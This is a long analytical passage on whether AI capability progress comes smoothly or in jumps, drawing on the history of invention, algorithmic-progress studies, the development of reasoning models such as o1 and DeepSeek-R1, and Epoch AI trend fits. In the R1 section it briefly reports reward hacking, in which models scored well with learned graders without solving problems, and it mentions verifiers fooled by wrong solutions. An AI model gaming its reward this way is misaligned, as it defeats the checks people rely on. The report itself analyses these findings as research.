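A large research field makes a stall less likely, because somebody is more likely to be working on the next method already when gains from the current one slow. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further and expect the separate discoveries of thousands of well-funded researchers to add up to a fairly steady flow.

The simplest way a large field could smooth out discovery is by having many teams attack the same problem in parallel. A team with a 10% chance of solving it each year will take ten years on average. If twenty independent teams have those odds, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one succeeds within a year, and the average wait falls to just over a year, which also makes the jumps smaller.

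Teams also publish weak early versions, as Christiano expects, and others improve them. When several groups are close to the same idea, a failure by the leader delays the field only until the next group reaches it. Once one group succeeds, the others copy it, and many more people look for improvements.

### What simultaneous invention measures

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 261 cases in 1961 and argued that discoveries made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

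*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley 2011) uses this literature to criticise patent theory's assumption that a lone genius can solve problems that stump the experts. Lemley holds that almost every one of several hundred significant technologies came from two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. His explanations for this fit AI fairly well. When a component such as a battery suddenly becomes much cheaper, many inventors see what it makes possible. Inventors also build on each other's work, so the thirteenth step of a process is likely to come soon after the twelfth.

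John Howells and Ron Katznelson objected that Lemley's sources don't establish that each case was an invention, or that the inventors worked simultaneously. In their critique (IPWatchdog, 2011), they complain that he drew conclusions about patents from scientific discoveries such as oxygen and evolution. The complaint about discoveries matters little for AI, because a new training method is as much a discovery as an invention, but the doubt about simultaneity is more serious.

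Lists of this kind also can't show how common simultaneous discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* draws instead on studies that covered a whole field. In structural biology, researchers found that two teams had worked on the same protein 2.9% of the time. They could count this because structural biologists deposit almost every finished protein model in a shared databank before they publish. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals beat them to about 2.5% of their projects. If an abandoned idea has a 2% to 3% chance each year of being published by someone else, it has a 54% to 67% chance of going unpublished for another 20 years.

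More important ideas attract more people. Clancy calculates that if their yearly chance of discovery is 10%, the probability of a 20-year gap falls to 12%. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter 2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and finds that 105 had more than one plausibly independent effort behind them, including efforts that only described a workable idea. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. The transistor counts toward the 105 because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something similar in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs succeeded, although he probably couldn't have built it with the materials of the time.

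These studies mostly measure how replaceable an inventor is, but continuity also depends on how soon the replacement arrives. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of finding a missed idea, the average wait is ten years. For a rival to have a 90% chance of finding it within six months, the average wait would have to be about 11 weeks. AI companies may well be that close behind one another on ideas they all think promising, but we can't establish that from the history of invention.

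It also can't show how many researchers a problem needs. Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. He concluded that funding several teams on the same hard problem is often worthwhile, because cutting duplication could leave the problem unsolved.

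Simultaneous invention is slight evidence against a steady flow of discoveries. If ten teams find the same method in one year because chips have just become fast enough, their successes share a cause and aren't independent. The field made only one advance that year, and none of that kind in the years when chips were too slow.

### How quickly a rival matched o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and published its weights and an account of the method. By the companies' own figures, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest with one attempt at each, and R1 solved 79.8%. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1-preview 73.3%. The full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, was a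 closer match to R1, with DeepSeek listing it at 79.2% on AIME and 75.7% on GPQA.

DeepSeek had done some of the groundwork before o1-preview came out, so copying it from scratch would probably have taken longer than 130 days. OpenAI was also still ahead, since it had already announced o3. Even so, DeepSeek matched a new kind of model in about four months without seeing how OpenAI had trained it.

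Such fast copying limits how long one company can keep a breakthrough to itself. It does less to smooth progress at the frontier, because the best available model defines the frontier. If o1-preview was a jump, the jump happened the day OpenAI released it, however soon others caught up. Progress becomes smoother afterwards, when several companies improve the method and release their improvements at different times.

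### Many small gains or a few large ones

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, so researchers can see what changed. In April 2026, METR used Anthropic's Claude Code to help classify the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. These records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR graded the depth of each idea as shallow (such as upgrading a software library), moderate, deep, or breakthrough (new research that others went on to adopt widely).

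Shallow and moderate ideas together gave about a 21-fold speed-up. Since speed-ups multiply, the deep ideas and breakthroughs gave the remaining factor of about 1.5 (31 ÷ 21), roughly 11% of the 31-fold total on a logarithmic scale. More than half of that 11% came from one idea, Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure for adjusting the model's numbers during training). *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists Muon's first record as a cut from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

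This evidence supports the many-contributions argument less than it seems to, because METR graded only what each contributor had to do for the contest. One record gained 30% from an easy switch to FlexAttention, a newly released tool that had not been easy to build. Ideas that contributors imported unchanged supplied about 55% of the logarithmic gain, ideas they adapted supplied another 32%, and ideas invented in the contest supplied the rest. So the contest mostly measures how fast a small group can absorb what a much larger field has discovered.

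Progress was also uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Measured logarithmically, about 79% of the total speedup came in the first eight months. METR also warns that the record leaves out failed ideas, and that the ideas that help train a model with 124 million parameters may differ from those that help train one a thousand times larger.

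Patel and Han separated improvements in training data from improvements in the models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. They couldn't compare losses fairly across different training texts, so they scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounted for two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

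Better data comes from broader collection and better ways of extracting and filtering text. Different teams can work on these and test them separately, so a large field should make steady progress on them. However, each yearly recipe or text collection combines many changes, so the experiment can't show whether a few of them mattered most. Patel and Han also tested at no more than 10^19 operations, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible.

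Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different result for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and in combination, trained transformers and the older LSTMs at a range of sizes, and extrapolated to the compute of 2023's large runs. They estimated that the best methods of 2023 needed about 3,360 times less compute than an LSTM. The switch to transformers reduced compute 352-fold, a better balance between model size and amount of training text reduced it 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted reduced it 2.6-fold. The first two changes accounted for 88% of the gain on a log scale.

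Small improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining them gave 7.9-fold. A field that combines its published gains this way will therefore overestimate their total effect.

The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% in either direction. The study also left out improvements in data and in how models split text into tokens, and its total is 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Even if small improvements explain all of that shortfall, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

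Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. The NanoGPT contest and Patel and Han's experiment both start with transformers already in use, so they measure refinement within a paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues' period includes the switch to transformers. Together, the studies suggest that large fields refine a method through many contributions, but that the move to a new method can depend on a single idea.

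### Independent bets, not headcount

In the many-contributions formula, s ÷ (m × √N), N counts independent advances, not researchers. Suppose M researchers divide equally among B approaches, and everyone on the same approach succeeds or fails together. An approach then contributes M ÷ B times the result of one researcher, with a standard deviation of (M ÷ B) × s. Variances add across the B approaches, so the total has a standard deviation of M × s ÷ √B. The expected total is M × m, and dividing gives

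relative fluctuation = s ÷ (m × √B)

Hiring ten times as many people to work on the same approaches should produce more progress, but because M has dropped out, the progress will be just as uneven. If the approaches receive different shares of effort, the effective number of bets is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The table applies this to a field of 5,000 researchers, with s equal to m.

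| How 5,000 researchers divide their effort | Effective number of bets | Yearly fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a separate approach | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| 50 equal approaches | 50 | 14% |
| 10 equal approaches | 10 | 32% |
| 80% on one approach, 1% on each of 20 others | 1.6 | 80% |

People working on the same approach share only some of their luck. If they share half of the variance, ten equal approaches behave like about 20 independent bets. That smooths progress somewhat, but far less than thousands of independent bets would. Applying the same calculation to the shares of past gains that Gundlach and colleagues found gives about 1.8 effective contributions for all of 2012 to 2023.

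AI companies can try dozens of separate ways to improve data, optimizers or software, and many will work, but they probably have far fewer serious candidates for the next paradigm. Researchers also crowd onto problems that already look valuable. In the structural biology data that Clancy describes, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. When one company shows that a method works, its rivals move people and compute to it, so the field pursues fewer independent approaches.

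Large tests are scarce too. A company with as much experimental compute as its largest run uses could test a hundred ideas at 1% of full scale, but only ten at 10% or one at full scale, however many researchers it employs. A researcher who could test only small models would have badly underestimated the transformer. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate that its advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and later reached 352-fold, so part of its value arrived gradually as developers scaled it up. There may also be methods that make small models worse and large ones better.

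Secrecy affects both how quickly ideas spread and how many approaches researchers try. Lemley cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that when people guard knowledge closely, few can invent, so inventions become rarer. But isolation can also push researchers in different directions. Clancy reports that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations going to the other side's work fell by 85% from its prewar level, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year. Secrecy between AI companies might similarly give the field more independent approaches while slowing the spread of whatever works. The effect is probably weaker than in wartime, because staff move between companies and rivals learn what is possible from every release. DeepSeek could see from o1-preview that long written reasoning worked, even though OpenAI hadn't explained how to train for it.

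The next discovery could also come from outside the favoured approach, as Byrnes expects. Clancy thinks a field is most likely to miss ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes such inventions, such as electrical induction, and multiple efforts were still common overall. He calls this weak evidence, because he didn't compare how often these inventions had multiple efforts with how often inventions whose value was obvious from the start did.

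Spreading some effort across many alternative approaches protects a field against a long stall, though it does little to smooth progress. In the last row of the table, 20 approaches each receive 1% of the effort. If each has an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds that year, and the average wait for the first one is about a year and a half. But most researchers and compute would still be on the main approach when the breakthrough came, so the switch could be abrupt.

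## Whether reasoning models could have been foreseen before o1

Researchers can foresee what kind of method will work without knowing when it will work or how much it will add. For reasoning models, foreseeing the direction meant predicting that language models would gain from working through problems at length, and that developers could train them to do so by rewarding correct answers. Foreseeing the date and size meant predicting when this would start to work well and how many years of ordinary progress it would be worth.

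If enough people foresee the direction of a new paradigm, they should invest early, which leaves less compute overhang when the method starts to work. Foreseeing the date and the size of the gains lets people plan, but doesn't by itself make progress smoother. The public record before September 2024 indicated the direction well but contained almost nothing about the date, and it was misleading about the size of the gains on the hardest problems.

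### Trading training for thinking time

An early hint came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, for which Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play the board game Hex. The programs used DeepMind's AlphaZero method, which combines a network that suggests promising moves with a search that looks ahead through them. Jones could make a program stronger by training its network more or by letting it search more before each move, and found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. Jones had measured this trade-off at the suggestion of Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and was surprised by how simple it was.

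Language models had no such search, and one early mistake usually spoiled a whole solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a crude substitute in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained it a little further on GSM8K, a new set of grade-school maths problems, and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. GPT-3 then wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

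Cobbe and colleagues also estimated that, if the trend continued, a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. Seventeen months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, which *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du et al., 2024) lists at 91%. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but it was almost certainly far smaller than 10^16 parameters, because training a model that large on ten trillion tokens would have taken about 30,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

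The extrapolation was explicitly naive and assumed that only the model's size would change. It was meant to show that the field needed methods that scaled better, and it was right about the direction of research. But better pretraining and prompting solved the problem much sooner than OpenAI's own researchers had expected. People were often surprised by when advances came, even before any change of paradigm.

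One of the changes they hadn't allowed for came three months later. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their steps by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat GPT-3 paired with its verifier.

They also tested why the technique worked. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, so that it used extra compute without reasoning. In another, it explained its reasoning only after answering. Both gave about the same score as ordinary prompting, so writing out the reasoning before the answer seemed to cause the improvement. The technique started to help at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, so researchers without access to very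 large models had little reason to be impressed.

### Learning from attempts that worked

The next idea was to train models on the reasoning itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write reasoning and an answer for each of many questions. They fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the process with the improved model. The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters and scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

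They pointed out that this approximates reinforcement learning. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's average reward then rises fastest if training adjusts its numbers in the direction

average over attempts of: reward × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability that the model writes that attempt, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises this probability fastest. Wrong attempts have a reward of 0, so they don't affect the update, just as in STaR, which discards them. So a public paper had described the core of the reasoning-model recipe two and a half years before o1-preview.

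Zelikman and colleagues also noted that the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so it stops improving once it can't solve any new ones. They partly got around this by showing the model the answer and asking for reasoning that led to it. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to get the loop started.

Researchers kept refining the idea. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, describes Quiet-STaR, which trained a model to generate short hidden thoughts alongside each token it predicted. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method that DeepSeek later used for R1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and GRPO scores each one against the others:

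advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how well an attempt was going, but GRPO does not.

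The gains were still modest. This training raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition-style high-school problems. A month later, Havrilla and colleagues reported similar gains with Meta's Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They gave the models a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and compared several training algorithms. The best, a relative of STaR, raised the smaller model's score on GSM8K from 41% to 48% and the larger one's from 48% to 53%, but scores levelled off after two rounds.

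They attributed the limited gains to the models' failure to explore much beyond the solutions they could already produce. The study was careful, tested nearly the right method, and was published six months before o1-preview. Anyone who relied on it would reasonably have expected reinforcement learning on correct answers to raise scores by only a few points.

### The detour through step-by-step grading

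OpenAI's best-known public work on reasoning in 2023 favoured a different approach. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared a grader that judged only whether a solution reached the right answer with one that judged every step. People labelled 800,000 steps to train the second grader. GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and each grader picked the one it rated best. The solutions picked by the step-by-step grader were right on 78.2% of the test problems from MATH, clearly more than those picked by the answer-only grader. The step-by-step grader also did better on recent science and maths exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

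Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions "a natural next step", but deliberately left it out. Their experiment therefore showed which grader was better at choosing among finished solutions, but not which signal would be better for training, because training can use a program that checks answers instead of a learned grader.

Many researchers followed the step-by-step route. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that used random continuations of partial solutions to label steps automatically instead of by hand. Any such grader can be fooled by wrong solutions, a problem Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed in 2021. Their scores rose until the verifier was choosing among 400 solutions and then fell, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that fooled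 it. Training a model against a learned grader would make this worse, because training pushes the model toward whatever the grader rewards.

### The step that was missing

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a successful method for training a reasoning model. DeepSeek started from its base model V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. For the first version, R1-Zero, the developers skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on human-written examples. A short prompt told the model to think before answering. Simple rules scored each response on whether the answer was right or the code passed its tests, and on whether it followed the required format. The GRPO algorithm then used these scores to train the model by reinforcement learning.

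At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses got steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Both its score and response length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

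Most of the important decisions removed something. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the work developed, notes that DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning had relied heavily on supervised data that took a long time to collect. DeepSeek also dropped several techniques that looked more sophisticated:

- Learned graders. The model found ways to get high scores from them without solving the problems, a failure known as reward hacking.
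- Step-by-step grading. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A learned step grader also brought back reward hacking and would have needed retraining.
- Tree search in the style of AlphaGo. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and when DeepSeek limited the branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The model that guided the search was also hard to train.

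The other requirement was a strong enough base model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they consistently failed to improve much on AIME and started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the main ingredients were hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough compute.

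A simple calculation suggests why the base model matters so much. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail, because they all get the same score. If each attempt has a 15.6% chance of success, at least one succeeds 93% of the time. At a 1% chance, this falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to less than 2%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so a model that averages 15.6% will solve some almost every time and others almost never. Still, a weak model learns very little from hard problems and soon runs out of things to learn from easy ones. Havrilla and colleagues were probably training weak models on easy problems.

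Small models seem to have had more trouble discovering long reasoning than using it. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples written by R1, and it scored 55.5% on AIME, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But there was no firm size threshold for discovering it. When DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, it scored 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary version. The original mathematics model came out in August 2024, before o1-preview, so it couldn't have learned the method from o1's output.

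The method might have worked earlier. DeepSeek's recipe took another company's 32-billion-parameter model to 47% on AIME, slightly above o1-preview's 44.6%. OpenAI had GPT-4's base model well before Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned it for their May 2023 paper. That model may well have been strong enough for the recipe to work, in which case reasoning models could have arrived a year or more before they did. But the models DeepSeek used had newer training data, and V3's included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped. Testing the plain recipe on a 2022 model, with no later text in its training data, would give better evidence.

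### How much outsiders could work out

Some people had started to estimate the value of extra thinking before o1. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published in 2023. They expected each of several techniques to reduce training compute by around a factor of ten if a developer used 10 to 100 times more compute for inference, which is when the model answers questions.

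This estimate has held up fairly well. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared models on GPQA. A model trained with 10^24 operations needed about 1.6 million tokens to match one trained with 10^25 operations that used about 111,000. That is about 14 times as many, within the 2023 range. MIRI adds that a weaker model eventually stops gaining from more thinking, which limits how far extra inference can replace training.

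Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* examined a broader range of improvements made after pretraining. It estimated that some improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost of the original training. This was a useful warning that better methods could improve capabilities without a larger model.

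The last major result before o1-preview was *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024). It tested ways for one of Google's PaLM 2 models to use extra compute on MATH problems, either by revising its answers or by searching for solutions with a grader that scored each step. On problems the model could already solve some of the time, this could beat a model about 14 times larger. Snell, Lee and colleagues suggested that developers would eventually spend less compute on pretraining and more on answering.

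We can convert these estimates into ordinary progress at the earlier rate of about 11.2-fold growth in effective compute a year. The table treats a model 30 times larger as using 30 times more training compute, which assumes both models were trained on the same amount of text.

| Estimate published before o1 | Equivalent gain in training compute | Time on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions (Cobbe and colleagues) | 30-fold | 17 months |
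| Training on successful reasoning (Zelikman and colleagues) | 30-fold | 17 months |
| Extra inference, per technique (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 10-fold | 11 months |
| Improvements after pretraining (Epoch AI) | 5- to 20-fold | 8 to 15 months |
| Revision or search at answer time (Snell and colleagues) | 14-fold | 13 months |

Anyone who had collected these figures would have had good reason to expect a gain worth about a year. The estimates weren't independent, and most applied to particular tests, but they were close enough together to be useful.

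A study published a month before OpenAI released o1-preview was a poor guide to the model's performance on hard mathematics. In it, Snell and colleagues found that extra thinking helped very little on the most difficult problems in their test, where more pretraining worked better. But o1-preview's AIME score was nearly five times GPT-4o's. Snell and colleagues had studied ways to use a model at answer time, with only some fine-tuning beforehand. They hadn't tested large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to use that time well, and they said that better methods could change the result.

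### Leaks, forecasts and surprise

News reports gave the only real hint about timing. On 23 November 2023, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed a Reuters story about a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly solve grade-school maths. The day before the board dismissed him, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he had been present for a major advance within the previous couple of weeks. According to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post, the model had vast computing resources, and its success made researchers very optimistic.

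Outsiders had trouble judging what this meant. Reuters couldn't verify the model's abilities, and a source of The Verge, cited by The Decoder, said the board never received the letter in which researchers had supposedly warned about the discovery. GPT-4 already solved 91% of GSM8K, so grade-school maths didn't sound like much of an advance. People who guessed at the method from the name Q* thought of Q-learning, an older form of reinforcement learning, and A*, a search algorithm. That led them towards AlphaGo-style search, which DeepSeek later tried and abandoned. Someone who ignored these details and forecast that OpenAI would release a new kind of reasoning model within a year would have been right, since o1-preview came out about ten months later.

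Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until spring 2024, came closest to a full forecast in the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that models had a large unused capacity to think for longer, and that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their mistakes. The forecast was very accurate about the direction of the advance and fairly accurate about its size. It is weaker evidence that the public could have foreseen reasoning models, because Aschenbrenner may have had some idea of what OpenAI was testing.

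The journalist Garrison Lovely made a clearer mistake in June 2024, predicting that the next generation of language models would disappoint and writing that nothing since GPT-4 had been more than a marginal improvement. Soon after OpenAI announced o3 in December, Lovely admitted in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that this was wrong, mainly because of reasoning models. The forecast was partly right about pretraining, since the loss of OpenAI's released models had barely moved, but it failed because Lovely assumed that nothing else would replace pretraining as a source of progress.

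Lovely describes people who followed AI closely as shocked by o3's results. On a test of fixing real software problems, the best score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. When o3 was announced, o1-preview had been public for three months, so these people already knew the direction but were still surprised by the pace. Most large news sites didn't mention the announcement, and the next day's headlines in several major papers suggested that AI was slowing down. These are one writer's impressions, and people who had expected the gains had less reason to post about them. But the impressions suggest that wide publication of an idea doesn't make most people expect its results.

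### Guarding against hindsight

It is easy to read the record backwards and pick out STaR and GRPO as obvious steps towards o1. A fair test is whether a reader in early 2024 could have told them apart from other ideas that looked equally good. Some of the main competitors were:

- Better graders for finished or partial solutions. These had the strongest published results, including OpenAI's 78.2% on MATH. They remained useful for choosing among answers, but DeepSeek didn't need them to train R1-Zero.
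- Search through trees of possible reasoning steps. This had beaten the best human players at Go and seemed to many people the natural way to make a language model think.
- Asking models to criticise and revise their own answers. Snell and colleagues report mixed earlier results and little success on mathematics without special training.
- Hidden thoughts before every token, as in Quiet-STaR. R1 instead writes one long stretch of reasoning before its answer.
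- Training on examples labelled good or bad, then asking for good ones. Havrilla and colleagues found that this did worse than simply keeping the correct solutions.

A reader who thought these five approaches and plain reinforcement learning were equally likely to work would have given plain reinforcement learning, the correct recipe, about a 17% chance. Someone following the evidence in March 2024 might have gone lower, since one of the most direct tests of plain reinforcement learning had just shown small gains. The broader claim that models would benefit from more thinking deserved a much higher probability, because all six approaches relied on it.

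Whether reasoning models were foreseeable depends on how precise the prediction is. By 2022, researchers could have predicted that models would improve by thinking longer. They probably couldn't have predicted that large-scale reinforcement learning on correct answers would beat search and step-by-step grading, except perhaps inside a company that could test it on a strong model. There were warnings that learned graders were easy to fool, and Snell and colleagues found that a grader trained on OpenAI's published labels was easy to exploit. But researchers could have responded by building better graders, as many did.

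### Why foresight leaves the path uneven

Knowing the direction of progress improves forecasts on average, but it does not make progress smooth. Suppose everyone knows that a method will eventually add 1.5 years of progress in one release, and that it has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, with an average wait of two years. After two years, there is a 63% chance that it has arrived, so the best forecast of the gain is 0.95 years. The real gain will be either zero or 1.5 years, so even this forecast will be wrong by at least half a year of progress.

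If the gain from reasoning models had come from ten independent methods, each contributing a tenth as much, the typical forecast error would have been about two-thirds smaller. Errors on the separate methods would partly cancel, as they do when many small advances add up over a year. The field had many ideas, but most of the gain depended on one of them working at scale.

Foresight could still smooth progress indirectly by attracting investment early, but the evidence from this case is mixed. OpenAI worked on the problem from at least 2021 and had a prototype by late 2023, which fits Christiano's view of how companies invest. But in 2024 developers were still using only a small share of their compute for this kind of training, although the basic idea had been public since STaR. Knowing that the method might work was evidently not enough to attract large amounts of compute, which supports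 Yudkowsky's view.

Early tests were also misleading, because reinforcement learning on correct answers improved small models by a few points at most but worked on larger ones. The transformer's advantage also grew with scale, but small tests of this method could make it look like a failure. If the next paradigm behaves the same way, researchers may already have published it and moved on. Companies could find such methods sooner by retesting old failures on each new generation of base models, though each retest would take compute away from the method that already works.

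## Whether the arrival of reasoning models was a jump or a continuation

Research published before o1-preview gave reason to expect a gain worth about a year of ordinary progress. The scores of the models that followed can be used to check that figure and to test whether the gain was a jump, a change in slope, or both. This is hard because few models set records around the time of the change, and several quite different curves fit all of their scores closely.

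### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability: ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and scores on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling makes a straight line.

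The simplest candidate was one straight line through all the data. Six others let progress speed up: a line with at most one kink, a line that steepens slowly, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The last candidate fitted separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models, which allows for both a jump and a change in slope.

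A more flexible curve will almost always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. For ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024, three months before o1-preview. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One was to draw a line between successive record-holders, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be improving faster. It also checked whether dropping a single observation or a short stretch of data would change which curve predicted best.

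On ECI, time horizons and mathematics, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of a speed-up.

The three positive results are good evidence that progress got faster, but weaker evidence of a jump. On each individual measure, several of the accelerating curves also did well, and quadratic and exponential curves have no jump. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't pin down the growth rate. No one could have used the best-performing curve to forecast from the June 2024 cutoff, because no reasoning models were public then.

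The word "reasoning" also covers three changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, developers did much more reinforcement learning, and users could apply far more compute to each answer. Epoch AI's curves show that the trend changed at about that time, but not which change was responsible.

WeirdML scores may have stayed on their old trend because models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on that kind of work. Alternatively, Epoch AI could have missed a real change, since it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. If the first explanation is right, the speed-up was largest where companies focused their training.

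The three measures that sped up all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks without such checks. ECI and the mathematics index also share some tests, so the three results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

### How many years early

In a later update with scores up to August 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It also publishes a score for each model, so we can apply AI Impacts' years-early formula from the start of the report.

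Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index from June 2024 with a score of 130.0. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored slightly higher. The full o1 followed in December. The table compares o1-mini and o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet under two possible rates of earlier progress.

| | o1-mini (12 September 2024) | o1 (17 December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
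| ECI score (90% range) | 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0) | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| Gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 points | 12.7 points |
| Progress at 6 points a year | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Years early at 6 points a year | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Progress at 3 points a year | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| Years early at 3 points a year | 2.0 | 3.7 |

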